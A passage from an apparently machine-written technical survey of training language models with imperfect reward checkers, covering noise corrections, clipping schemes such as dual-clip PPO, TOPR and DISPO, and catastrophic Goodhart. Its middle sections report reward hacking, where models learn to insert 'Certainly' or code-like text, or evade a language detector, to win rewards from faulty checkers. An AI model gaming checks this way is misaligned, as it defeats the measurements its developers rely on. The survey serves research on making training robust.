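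On average, a 20% false-positive rate has the same effect as giving every bad answer partial credit of 0.2, so the same remedy applies. After the trainer subtracts 0.2 from every reward, a bad answer has a weight of 0.8 if it passes and −0.2 if it fails, so its expected weight is zero. But this brings back negative updates, and it works only if every bad answer is equally likely to pass.

### Random errors and the average update

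A grading error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. The average recorded reward for an answer a is then

f + (1 − f − m) R*(a)

where R*(a) is the correct reward, 0 or 1. The factor 1 − f − m is called Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that tosses a coin, and negative for one that is wrong more often than chance.

The constant f shifts every reward equally, so subtracting the group's mean reward removes it. The average update is then the one that correct rewards would have given, multiplied by Youden's index. As long as the index is positive, random errors shrink the average update without changing its direction.

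They also make individual updates noisier. If the learner always gets a question wrong, a group of eight answers should produce no update. With 20% false positives, at least one of the eight passes in 83% of groups, and when only one passes, GRPO assigns it a large advantage of +2.65. These mistaken updates cancel out over many groups, but a gate that amplifies rare successes would also amplify these false ones.

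GRPO's division by the standard deviation weakens the signal further. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that random errors multiply its expected gradient by

(1 − f − m) σ/σ̃

where σ is the standard deviation of the correct rewards and σ̃ that of the recorded ones. With f = 0.2 and m = 0.3, this factor is 0.50 for a question that the learner gets right half the time, but 0.26 for one it gets right 5% of the time. Dividing by a small standard deviation normally amplifies rare successes, and false positives keep the standard deviation large.

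Random errors can also lower the final accuracy if training includes a KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With a penalty of strength λ, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of a right answer by exp(1/λ). Random errors reduce this factor to exp((1 − f − m)/λ). For a model that starts at 20% accuracy, with λ = 0.25, the best policy is right 93% of the time with a perfect checker but 65% of the time when 1 − f − m (Youden's index) is 0.5. Longer training wouldn't close this gap. El Mansouri and colleagues prove a similar result for GRPO, in which a policy trained on noisy rewards still beats the starting policy but levels off below one trained on clean rewards.

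### Correcting for known error rates

If the trainer knows f and m, noise-corrected GRPO replaces the recorded reward R̃ with

R̂ = (R̃ − f) / (1 − f − m)

With f = 0.2 and m = 0.3, the reward becomes 1.6 for a pass and −0.4 for a fail. A right answer passes 70% of the time, so its reward averages 1, while a wrong answer passes 20% of the time and its reward averages 0.

Ordinary GRPO would cancel this correction, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages for R̃ and R̂. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the standard deviation of the correct rewards. They also apply the correction to Dr. GRPO, a variant that only subtracts the mean. In that case, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/(1 − f − m), which is 2 in this example. This is equivalent to a higher learning rate with a weaker KL penalty. It can restore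 final accuracy lost to the penalty, but it can't identify which answers passed by mistake. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes an earlier correction as effectively a change in learning rate.

That earlier work, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), proposes the formula above and an alternative, the forward correction, that needs only the false-negative rate m. The forward correction gives a pass the weight m and a fail the weight m − 1. These weights average zero for right answers and −(1 − f − m) for wrong ones, so on average the method trains only on wrong answers. On the learner's own samples, the average update points in the direction of the true gradient. Cai and colleagues found the forward correction more stable than the other correction under heavy noise.

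Contaminated data could reverse that ranking. The forward correction is the same as plain REINFORCE with a baseline of 1 − m, and Arnal and colleagues showed that high baselines can ruin training on outside data. If the trainer doesn't also subtract the group mean, the formula for R̂ has a baseline of f and on average promotes only right answers. Both groups trained on recent samples from the learner itself, so their experiments don't settle whether contaminated data would reverse the ranking.

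#### Results

El Mansouri and colleagues first flipped correct rewards at known rates. They then used two reward models, networks trained to score answers, and estimated the models' error rates on 20% of the training questions. The table shows accuracy on grade-school maths problems after training with Dr. GRPO. With correct rewards, the Qwen model scored 74.3% and the Llama model 65.7%.

| Learner | Source of errors | False positives | False negatives | Uncorrected | Corrected |
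|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Artificial flips | 10% | 20% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Artificial flips | 40% | 50% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Artificial flips | 10% | 20% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Artificial flips | 40% | 50% | 35.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-based reward model | 21.6% | 32.4% | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-based reward model | 21.6% | 32.4% | 64.0% | 68.5% |
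| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 52.5% | 59.2% |

On a coding task, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs, the correction raised accuracy from 9.0% to 10.5% for Qwen and from 8.6% to 8.7% for Llama.

With light noise, the Llama model trained with the correction did better than the one trained on correct rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation. But the correction only rescales the advantages, so the difference may instead arise because the clean run used too low a learning rate or too strong a penalty.

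A control experiment with ordinary GRPO also raises doubts about the smaller gains. One version used the corrected rewards but divided them by their own standard deviation, which by the paper's argument should have the same effect as no correction. It scored 72.8%, compared with 76.5% without correction. If chance can produce a gap of nearly four points, it could also account for the full method's gains of 2.7 and 2.8 points in the two GRPO comparisons with reward models.

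The estimated error rates may be inaccurate too. El Mansouri and colleagues measured false positives using wrong answers they made by changing numbers in correct ones, but a learner's own mistakes may be more convincing. An inaccurate estimate matters little if the grading errors are purely random, because it only changes the size of the update.

### How much random error training tolerates

Some models learn well from very noisy rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues, who inverted the rewards on 40% of questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the inversions. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when they inverted the rewards on 30% of questions, although Youden's index was 0.4.

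Tolerance for grading errors also depends on how they are distributed. In experiments by Plesner and colleagues, flipping the rewards of whole groups at rates up to 15% lowered the best validation reward by less than two points, whereas flipping 10% of individual samples lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Losses in the synthetic tests by El Mansouri and colleagues ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points. Gupta and Joshi note that those runs didn't clip the importance ratio, and that restoring clipping in a short test raised the uncorrected result by about six points. El Mansouri and colleagues found that clipping stabilizes updates but doesn't replace the correction.

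False positives seem to do more harm than false negatives at the same Youden's index. In code-generation experiments from *Rate or Fate?*, with an index of 0.3, a model scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 with no errors. GRPO's normalisation may explain part of the difference. If the learner is right 10% of the time, a false-positive rate of 0.6 and a false-negative rate of 0.1 shrink its gradient to 19% of its error-free size, while swapping the two rates shrinks it to 27%. On questions that the learner usually gets right, false negatives shrink the gradient more. False positives are therefore most harmful on hard questions, where the base-rate formula also gives the largest share of wrongly rewarded samples.

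False negatives still do harm. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected were correct. The checker had rejected them mostly because of differences in language, formatting or notation. Repairing such errors raised a model's average score from 51.8% to 54.5%.

### Errors that depend on the answer

A correction based on average error rates fails when some wrong answers pass more often than others. In the multiplication example, suppose the checker always accepts the right answer, 102, and the wrong answer 112, but always rejects 92. The learner gives 112 three times as often as 92, so f is 0.75 and m is 0. The corrected reward is 1 for a pass and −3 for a fail.

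These rewards average to zero over the wrong answers, as intended, but the wrong answer 112 still gets 1, the same as the right answer. Training removes 92 and then stops, because every remaining answer passes. By then the false-positive rate has risen to 100%, so the correction would divide by zero.

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their proof assumes errors don't depend on the content of the answer. When they do, part of the bias remains, and its size depends on how the error rate covaries with the direction of the update. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates.

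#### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira and colleagues tested content-dependent errors by adding them to a perfect checker. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With correct rewards, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

False negatives mainly delayed learning, even in an extreme case where the checker rejected every answer written in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to insert repetitive English words that the language detector didn't classify as English. But a model can't learn a topic if the checker rejects every answer on it.

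False positives were more dangerous. When the checker accepted answers close to the correct one, nearly every answer passed by about step 50, and learning stalled. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy plateaued at 64.3% when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", compared with 85.6% for correct rewards. The models learned to begin with "Certainly" but usually kept their arithmetic intact. When the checker accepted any answer containing "python", the models learned to write code-like text followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy ended at 0.6%.

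To predict these outcomes, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage, computed from correct rewards, of the outputs that contain it. In tests with many three-token phrases, common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and common triggers with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear during training before they could do harm.

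Training on outside samples could remove that last protection, because a trigger that the learner almost never produces can still be common in a faulty generator's output, where the checker would reward it repeatedly. Egashira and colleagues trained only on the model's own outputs, so they didn't test this.

The overall error rate was a poor predictor of the final result. A checker that accepted errors on only one side of the correct answer produced fewer false positives at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but led to a worse final result. Using a perfect checker on every tenth step mostly prevented plateaus. Preventing collapse required one on every second step, and even then the models usually kept producing the trigger.

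Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied the general problem before people applied these methods to language models. They modelled a decision process in which the reward an agent observes can differ from the true reward. An agent may then choose a state where a faulty sensor reports the maximum reward over a state that is actually good. They found that standard methods do poorly in this setting, even when strong simplifying assumptions hold and the agent tries to compensate for the errors.

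Neither of their two remedies requires knowing average error rates. The first gives the agent other evidence about the true reward, which can sometimes solve the problem completely. Occasionally using a perfect checker is similar. The second makes the agent choose partly at random, so it optimises the observed reward less aggressively. This helps only partly, and only under some assumptions.

### Why random rewards sometimes raise scores

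If rewards are random, Youden's index and the average reward-weighted update are both zero. Yet Shao and colleagues, in *Spurious Rewards*, reported that random rewards raised a seven-billion-parameter Qwen maths model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on problems from a 2025 competition.

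One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment on newly generated calculation problems. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards produced small, unstable gains at best, and inverted rewards made performance collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to memorised answers, and it identifies particular layers where the network switches from reasoning to recall.

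Shao and colleagues instead attribute the gains to clipping, which makes the average update nonzero and can favour outputs that were already likely. For this Qwen model, those include solutions written in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation. According to Gupta and Joshi, it finds the clipping bias too small to provide a learning signal and reports gains in other model families too.

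*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes a broader account, in which random updates can strengthen useful behaviour that the prompt already elicits. It reports training an OLMo model with random rewards on questions made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the questions came with the usual instruction to solve a maths problem. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so a higher score after noisy training isn't evidence that the checker works.

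### When a few errors are enormous

When rewards are either 0 or 1, a grading error can change a reward by at most 1. A reward model can produce scores of any size, so a few huge errors can dominate the average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses this case by writing the recorded reward as the true value plus an error.

The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. The error's distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. For example, suppose the starting policy produces an error above t with probability 1/t². A new policy could behave almost identically but produce such an error with probability 10/t, which adds about 10 or more to the average recorded reward. For t = 1,000, the change affects 1% of outputs, and the KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.08 nats.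 For t = 1,000,000, it affects 0.001% of outputs, and the divergence is 0.00015 nats.

The KL penalty therefore becomes negligible while the recorded reward stays high, and the true value barely changes because nearly all outputs are unchanged. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can have an arbitrarily high recorded reward but no more true value than the starting policy, with almost no KL divergence from it. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the probability of an error of size t fell exponentially, as e⁻ᵗ, the same gain would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats, however large t was.

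The result is much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. If true value is unbounded and also light-tailed, it can grow without limit as the trainer relaxes the penalty.

The same distinction applies when a trainer keeps only samples with rewards above a threshold. If the errors are heavy-tailed, an extremely high score is more likely to come from a huge error than from an excellent output. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected samples falls back to the average for the original data.

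Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring random text and ordinary model outputs. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal, and the one ambiguous case was consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of outputs would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only a few hundredths of a point. So these models didn't seem vulnerable in this way, although light-tailed scores are only indirect evidence about the errors.

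The theorem also shows only that bad policies with low KL divergence exist, not that training will find them. Such policies can't exist if rewards are bounded. The favourable result requires independence, which probably doesn't hold in practice.

### Discounting updates with an unreliable sign

With some reward models, a trainer can estimate which scores are fragile. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the sign of the advantage, because a wrong sign makes training promote a bad answer or suppress a good one. Its method, SignCert-PO, calculates how much the reward model would have to change to flip each sign.

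The reward model converts an answer into a vector of features h and multiplies it by a vector of weights w to get a score. With the group mean as the baseline, the advantage of answer j is

Aⱼ = w · (hⱼ − h̄)

where h̄ is the group's average feature vector. The smallest change in w that makes this zero has length

Δⱼ = |Aⱼ| / ‖hⱼ − h̄‖

This length is called the certified sign-preservation radius. It is small when an answer differs from the rest of its group mostly in ways that hardly affect the score. SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δⱼ, where Δⱼ is the answer's radius and ε is the size of the change to guard against. Suppose two answers have an advantage of 1, but their features are 2 and 10 units from the average. Their radii are 0.5 and 0.1, so with ε = 0.2 their multipliers are 0.6 and −1.

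A negative multiplier reverses the update for a doubtful sample instead of only reducing its weight. The trainer sets ε so that a chosen share of each batch falls below it and has its updates reversed. In one set of tests, that share was 40%. Dropping those samples would be milder.

Ono and colleagues tested SignCert-PO on summarisation and following instructions. In place of human judges, a separate, stronger model compared each trained model's responses with human-written ones. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each trained model won. "Best alternative" is the best of three other methods designed to limit reward hacking.

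| Task and model | Before training | Dr. GRPO | Best alternative | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

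SignCert-PO came first in five of the six settings, but several leads were small, and many of the alternatives had only one run. With Pythia 1B, it also won by a wide margin for groups of 4, 8 and 16 answers. As training moved Pythia 1B away from its starting policy, the reward model's accuracy on Pythia's answers fell towards 50% with Dr. GRPO but stayed around 60% with SignCert-PO. SignCert-PO's gains were largest when the reward model had little training data. Each training step took about as long as with Dr. GRPO.

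The method still needed a KL penalty, because quality collapsed under both SignCert-PO and Dr. GRPO when the penalty was very weak. Ono and colleagues also used the stronger judge to choose the settings for every method, which someone training a model without such a judge couldn't do.

The radius measures how sensitive a sign is to small changes in the reward model, not whether the sign is correct. The two are related, since answers with larger radii agreed with the stronger judge more often. But if a reward model has firmly learned to reward a bad feature, such as a confident opening phrase, answers with that feature can have a large radius and keep nearly their full weight.

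## Importance weights and clipping

Even a perfect checker leaves bad samples over-represented in the data. The standard correction is importance weighting, which multiplies each sample's update by its importance ratio, π(a)/μ(a). This gives less weight to outputs that the sampler produces too often and more to those it produces too rarely.

### What exact weights restore

An answer a appears in the data at the rate μ(a), so the average weighted update is

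Σₐ μ(a) · [π(a)/μ(a)] · (R(a) − b) ∇log π(a) = Σₐ π(a) (R(a) − b) ∇log π(a) = ∇J

Importance weights cancel the sampler's probabilities, so the average update is the same as it would be with the learner's own samples. The baseline no longer affects this average, so it can't push the learner away from the data. The proof requires only that the sampler has some chance of giving each answer the learner might give, because no weight can bring back an answer that is missing from the data.

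In the multiplication example, a broken generator that always answered 92 supplied half the batch, and the average updates to the scores of 102, 112 and 92 were +0.30, 0 and −0.30. Weighting the three answers by 2, 2 and 0.18 changes the updates to +0.24, −0.18 and −0.06, the same as on clean data. Unequal weights make the average noisier, so 1,000 weighted samples here give about as much precision as 550 fresh ones. Exact ratios also restored learning in Osband's test with stale data on handwritten digits.

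### Why the weights are hard to use

Calculating the weights requires μ, which is often missing for logged data, and the calculation will omit any faulty source the trainer doesn't know about.

Some systems don't use the sampler's probabilities even when they could. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on answers from a worldwide network of computers that anyone could join. The answers came from earlier versions of the model, but the trainer computed each ratio's denominator from the policy at the start of the current optimisation step. Every ratio therefore starts at 1, however old the answer is, and then measures only how far the learner has moved within that step. In the multiplication example, weights computed this way would leave the contaminated update unchanged.

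In an open network, a contributor could also save money by generating answers with a smaller model. Jaghouar and colleagues check for this in several ways. In one, they examine the probabilities that the full model assigns to the submitted tokens. The distribution of these probabilities would have two separate peaks if a smaller model had chosen the tokens.

The other main difficulty is length, because a language model's importance ratio for a whole answer is the product of its token ratios. If each token's ratio were 1.001, the ratio for a 10,000-token answer would be about 22,000. Real token ratios fall on both sides of 1 and partly cancel, but the product still varies widely. An answer of that length typically has a ratio of about one-ninth at the Beam model's usual gap between sampler and learner. The average ratio is always 1, so a few answers must have very large ratios. If the logarithms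 of the ratios follow a bell curve, 1,000 weighted answers are worth only about 12 fresh ones.

Most algorithms for language models avoid this by giving each token its own ratio. That ratio corrects for how often the sampler produced the token after a given piece of text, but not for how often it produced that text. The weights vary much less, but the average update no longer equals the true gradient.

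Exact weights can work when answers are short. Le Roux and colleagues tried them on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with grade-school maths solutions of at most 512 tokens. Final accuracy matched their own method's, although the gradients kept growing as the learner moved away from the data. The damage was limited because the software scaled down any gradient with a norm above 1 and because only about a third of the samples were wrong. When they raised the length limit and made 60% of the samples wrong, exact weighting left the model worse than before training. After training, 31% of its outputs were what the paper calls "bad reasonings", compared with 12% for the base model.

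### PPO's clipped objective

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) keeps the importance ratio but limits how much the learner can gain by changing it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) defines the objective for a sample with ratio w and advantage A as

min( w A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. With ε = 0.2, a common choice, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. If the ratio is within the range, the two terms are equal and the sample gets the ordinary weighted update, w A ∇log π. Otherwise, the result depends on the sign of the advantage.

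| Advantage | Ratio | Objective | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Below 0.8 | w A | Continues with weight w |
| Positive | Above 1.2 | 1.2 A, a constant | Vanishes |
| Negative | Below 0.8 | 0.8 A, a constant | Vanishes |
| Negative | Above 1.2 | w A | Continues with weight w, which has no upper limit |

PPO drops a sample's update once the learner has moved far enough in the favoured direction, making a good output at least 20% more likely or a bad one at least 20% less likely. If the learner has moved that far the wrong way, PPO keeps the update that would correct it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that taking the minimum makes the objective a lower bound on the unclipped one.

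For a positive advantage, the weight never exceeds 1.2. A ratio below 0.8 gives a weight below 0.8, so the correction is small. For a negative advantage, the weight grows with the ratio. If the sampler gave a token in a failed answer a probability of 0.01 and the learner now gives it 0.5, the token's penalty counts fifty times as much as it would on fresh data.

*All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) argues that GRPO is more likely than PPO to penalize useful tokens heavily. PPO normally estimates a separate advantage for each token, so a useful token seldom gets a large negative one. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If an old failed answer contains a useful token that training has since made much more likely, GRPO penalizes that token heavily.

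On contaminated data, clipping removes the updates from failures that the learner rarely makes but a faulty source over-supplies, provided the trainer knows μ. In the multiplication example, 92 has a ratio of 0.18 and a negative advantage, so clipping removes its update. But it also removes the update for the right answer, 102, which has a ratio of 2 and a positive advantage. The learner would train only on samples of 112, each at double weight. The average updates to the scores would be +0.11 for 102, −0.13 for 112 and +0.02 for 92. These would still raise the expected reward, but they would also slightly raise the score of 92, a wrong answer.

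### Bounding the negative case

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, met the unbounded case while training an agent to play *Honor of Kings*, a battle game, on 600,000 processor cores and 1,064 GPUs. At this scale the data came from many policies, some of them far from the current one. Their repair, dual-clip PPO, changes the objective for negative advantages to

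max( PPO objective, c A )

where c is a constant greater than 1. If c is 3 and the advantage is −1, the token with a ratio of 50 contributes −3 to the objective instead of −50. The objective is flat once the ratio exceeds c, so dual-clip removes the update for such a token altogether. The learner then has to rely on other samples to make the token less likely, although this is a token that it has wrongly made more than c times as probable.

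The agent defeated top professional players, but the system had several other new components, so the victories are weak evidence that the clipping helped. *Honor of Kings Arena* (2022), which uses the same game as a research environment, found in an ablation that dual-clip was slightly better than ordinary PPO. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also adopted dual-clip, citing the variance that large ratios cause.

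Other papers add similar bounds. *Reinforcement Learning for High-dimensional Continuous Control in Biomechanics* (2019) clips the ratio at 1 + β when the advantage is negative, with β as a separate setting. *DCPO* (2025) caps the ratio at 10 whether the advantage is positive or negative. *INTELLECT-2* uses two-sided clipping, which adds an upper bound for negative advantages to GRPO, and lists its changes to the standard GRPO recipe among the factors crucial for stable training. Its ratios start at 1 in every step, however stale an answer was when it arrived, so the bound can only limit movement within a step.

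### Treating successes and failures differently

PPO's vanishing updates keep a learner close to the sampler, which is a drawback when the trainer wants to learn a lot from one dataset. Le Roux and colleagues designed tapered off-policy REINFORCE (TOPR) for that purpose. It gives each sample one of two weights, depending on the sign of its reward:

right answer: 1

wrong answer: π(a)/μ(a), but at most 1

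Le Roux and colleagues' rule for wrong answers prevents the unlimited push that they identified with their four-part loss. A wrong answer keeps its full weight as long as the learner is at least as likely as the sampler to give it. As the learner stops giving it, the ratio and the weight fall towards zero. They prove that the objective is bounded if the weight can fall all the way to zero, and unbounded if wrong answers always keep some minimum weight, however small. Capping the ratio at 1 also prevents PPO's very large penalties.

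Right answers need different treatment from wrong ones because exact importance weights slow learning from right answers that the learner rarely gives. If the sampler gives a right answer 10% of the time and the learner gives it 0.1% of the time, the exact weight is 0.01. TOPR keeps the weight at 1, as in fine-tuning on right answers.

Ignoring the ratio for right answers biases the update, but in a fairly safe direction. For a positive reward, it amounts to replacing the ratio x in the objective with 1 + log x, which is never larger than x. If all rewards are positive, the resulting surrogate is therefore a lower bound on the learner's expected reward. For negative rewards, the same replacement would make the surrogate an upper bound, which can keep rising while the expected reward falls, so wrong answers need the ratio.

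In the multiplication example, with the same baseline of 0.6, TOPR changes the three scores by +0.14, −0.08 and −0.06. It restores some of the pressure against 112 that the contamination had removed, and returns the pressure against 92 almost to its clean level. Like the other methods, this requires knowing that the sampler gave 92 more than half the time.

#### Tests on grade-school and competition maths

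Le Roux and colleagues published their tests, which used Llama 3 8B, in March 2025. They generated 16 solutions to each of the 7,473 training questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and 32 to each of 7,500 questions in MATH, a set of school competition problems. They then trained the model on these solutions in one pass, with rewards of 1 and −1, no baseline and no KL penalty. Because they generated the solutions before training, the data became more outdated as the model changed.

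"Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE" compared its method, TOPR, with plain REINFORCE, PPO with ε = 0.2, and direct preference optimization (DPO) on GSM8K. DPO trains on pairs of answers and widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the better and the worse one. In the paper's learning curves, plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end its outputs were overwhelmingly malformed. PPO soon stopped improving because most samples had left the clipping range. DPO did better but still finished well below TOPR. A possible reason is that DPO's objective can rise while the right answer becomes less likely, as long as the wrong answer's log-probability falls further.

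TOPR almost doubled the base model's first-try accuracy on MATH. Training on right answers alone was stable but gave substantially lower accuracy on GSM8K. The gain from using wrong answers came from questions that the model had rarely or never solved.

Le Roux and colleagues found that accuracy peaked when right answers had only about 10% to 20% of the total weight. They built one dataset with 10% right answers and another with 50%, used the baseline to vary how much the right answers counted, and saw the peak in the same range for both. They then applied this result over several rounds of sampling and training. For each question they drew 64 solutions, kept only the first right one, and filled the rest of the batch with wrong ones. This raised first-try accuracy on GSM8K to 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for ordinary sampling. It helped less in the early rounds on MATH, when right answers were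 still scarce.

They also trained the 8B model to judge whether solutions to MATH problems were correct. Its accuracy as a judge rose from 32.6% to 70.9%, largely because the share of judgements the software couldn't parse fell from 34.2% to 0.9%. Voting among 32 solutions to each problem gave 55.5% accuracy without a judge, 56.7% with the untrained judge and 61.5% with the trained judge.

Right answers may not always need full weight. Truncating the ratio to between 0 and 1 for all samples produced a slightly higher peak accuracy than TOPR, but unlike TOPR, it couldn't recover when right answers had very little weight. TOPR's ratio is also a product over all the tokens in an answer, and the answers tested were short. For a modern reasoning model that writes tens of thousands of tokens, the ratio for a failed answer could fall to almost zero after very little training, and the model would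 then learn from little except its successes.

### Bounds that move during training

*BAPO* keeps PPO's token-level ratios but adjusts the clipping range at every update, aiming for at least 40% of the loss to come from tokens with positive advantages. The range starts at 0.6 to 1.2. If the share from positive tokens is too low, BAPO raises the upper end in steps of 0.05, to at most 3, which readmits positive tokens that the learner has already made much more likely. It also raises the lower end in steps of 0.02, to at most 0.9, which removes more of the negative tokens that the learner has already made less likely.

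The case for moving the two ends this way rests partly on a measurement showing that tokens with ratios far from 1 tended to be improbable. A fixed range therefore mostly blocks updates on improbable tokens. Blocking the positive updates stops the learner from broadening its choices, so entropy falls. In a preliminary test, raising the upper end improved performance and slowed the fall in entropy. Lowering the lower end, which lets through more negative updates, hurt performance and made entropy fall faster.

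*BAPO* ran its main tests on two maths models it had already fine-tuned on worked solutions. It scored them on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition with 30 problems a year, and averaged the scores over 16 attempts.

| Model | Test | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | BAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | AIME 2024 | 66.9% | 69.2% | 70.8% |
| 7 billion parameters | AIME 2025 | 59.0% | 59.2% | 62.5% |
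| 32 billion parameters | AIME 2024 | 84.4% | 84.6% | 87.1% |
| 32 billion parameters | AIME 2025 | 78.1% | 78.8% | 80.0% |

BAPO's lead over GRPO ranges from 1.2 to 3.3 points, or at most one extra problem out of 30. Averaging over attempts reduces the noise in the scores but not the variation between training runs. The difference was larger for a three-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, where BAPO scored 66.0% and GRPO scored 58.4%. BAPO also beat GRPO at every level of staleness tested, and it trained more stably when answers included segments from several versions of the model.

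The method doesn't bound the weight when the advantage is negative, which is the case dual-clip addresses. It still takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, so a token with a negative advantage and a ratio of 50 keeps a weight of 50.

### Separate bounds for right and wrong answers

Karaman, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *DISPO*, clip the weight instead of the objective. A token's update is then

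clip(w) A ∇log π

so a ratio outside the range changes the size of the update without removing it. An earlier method, CISPO, does the same with one range for all tokens. DISPO has separate lower and upper bounds for right and wrong answers, which makes four settings. Karaman and colleagues allow weights from 0.8 to 11 for tokens in right answers and from 0 to 101 for tokens in wrong ones.

The experiments compared DISPO with CISPO and DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses PPO's objective with a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.28, by training three Qwen3 base models on maths problems. One of the models has 30 billion parameters but activates only about 3.3 billion for each token.

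| Model | Test | DAPO | CISPO | DISPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | AIME 2024 | 38.3% | 43.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | AIME 2025 | 27.5% | 30.8% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | AIME 2024 | 50.2% | 55.4% | 61.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | AIME 2025 | 39.0% | 40.8% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | AIME 2024 | 45.8% | 48.5% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | AIME 2025 | 31.3% | 35.6% | 38.1% |

DISPO had the highest score in 14 of 15 comparisons across these and three other benchmarks, though some of the leads were small. On MATH-500, for example, the 14B model scored 94.6% with DISPO, 93.2% with CISPO and 91.9% with DAPO.

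The original bounds for CISPO were never published, so Karaman and colleagues chose a range of 0 to 101, which hardly clips anything. Their version of CISPO therefore treats wrong answers exactly as DISPO does. The two differ only in their bounds on right answers, where DISPO keeps the weight between 0.8 and 11. The lower bound resembles the full weight TOPR gives to successes.

#### What happens without each bound

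In ablations on the 14B model, allowing weights above 1 for right answers made the model's output more varied and sped up learning, but accuracy slowly declined later in training. Allowing weights below 1 made the output less varied and helped only modestly. Allowing both gave higher accuracy than either alone.

Tight bounds on the weights of wrong answers caused sudden collapse. When Karaman and colleagues didn't let the weight fall below 1, training kept strongly penalizing tokens that the model had already made unlikely, and its answers shrank towards zero length. TOPR's theory predicts trouble when wrong answers keep a minimum weight, as they did here.

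When they instead capped the weight at 1, the model started to repeat itself endlessly and accuracy collapsed. They argue that when the learner wrongly favours a token, the token's probability is close to 1, so its gradient is small and it needs the extra weight to be unlearned. This seems to conflict with TOPR, which also caps the weight of wrong answers at 1 and trained stably. The difference may come from where the cap applies. TOPR gives a whole answer one weight, so capping it doesn't change how the tokens in that answer compare with each other, whereas a cap on each token's ratio weakens the penalty on the tokens the learner has come to favour most. TOPR's tests also used shorter answers and far less training on each one.

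The same result suggests that a low value of c in dual-clip PPO could prevent the learner from correcting its own mistakes, because the method removes the update for a wrongly favoured token once its ratio exceeds c. DISPO's limit of 101 only guards against extreme ratios.

### Preventing the mismatch

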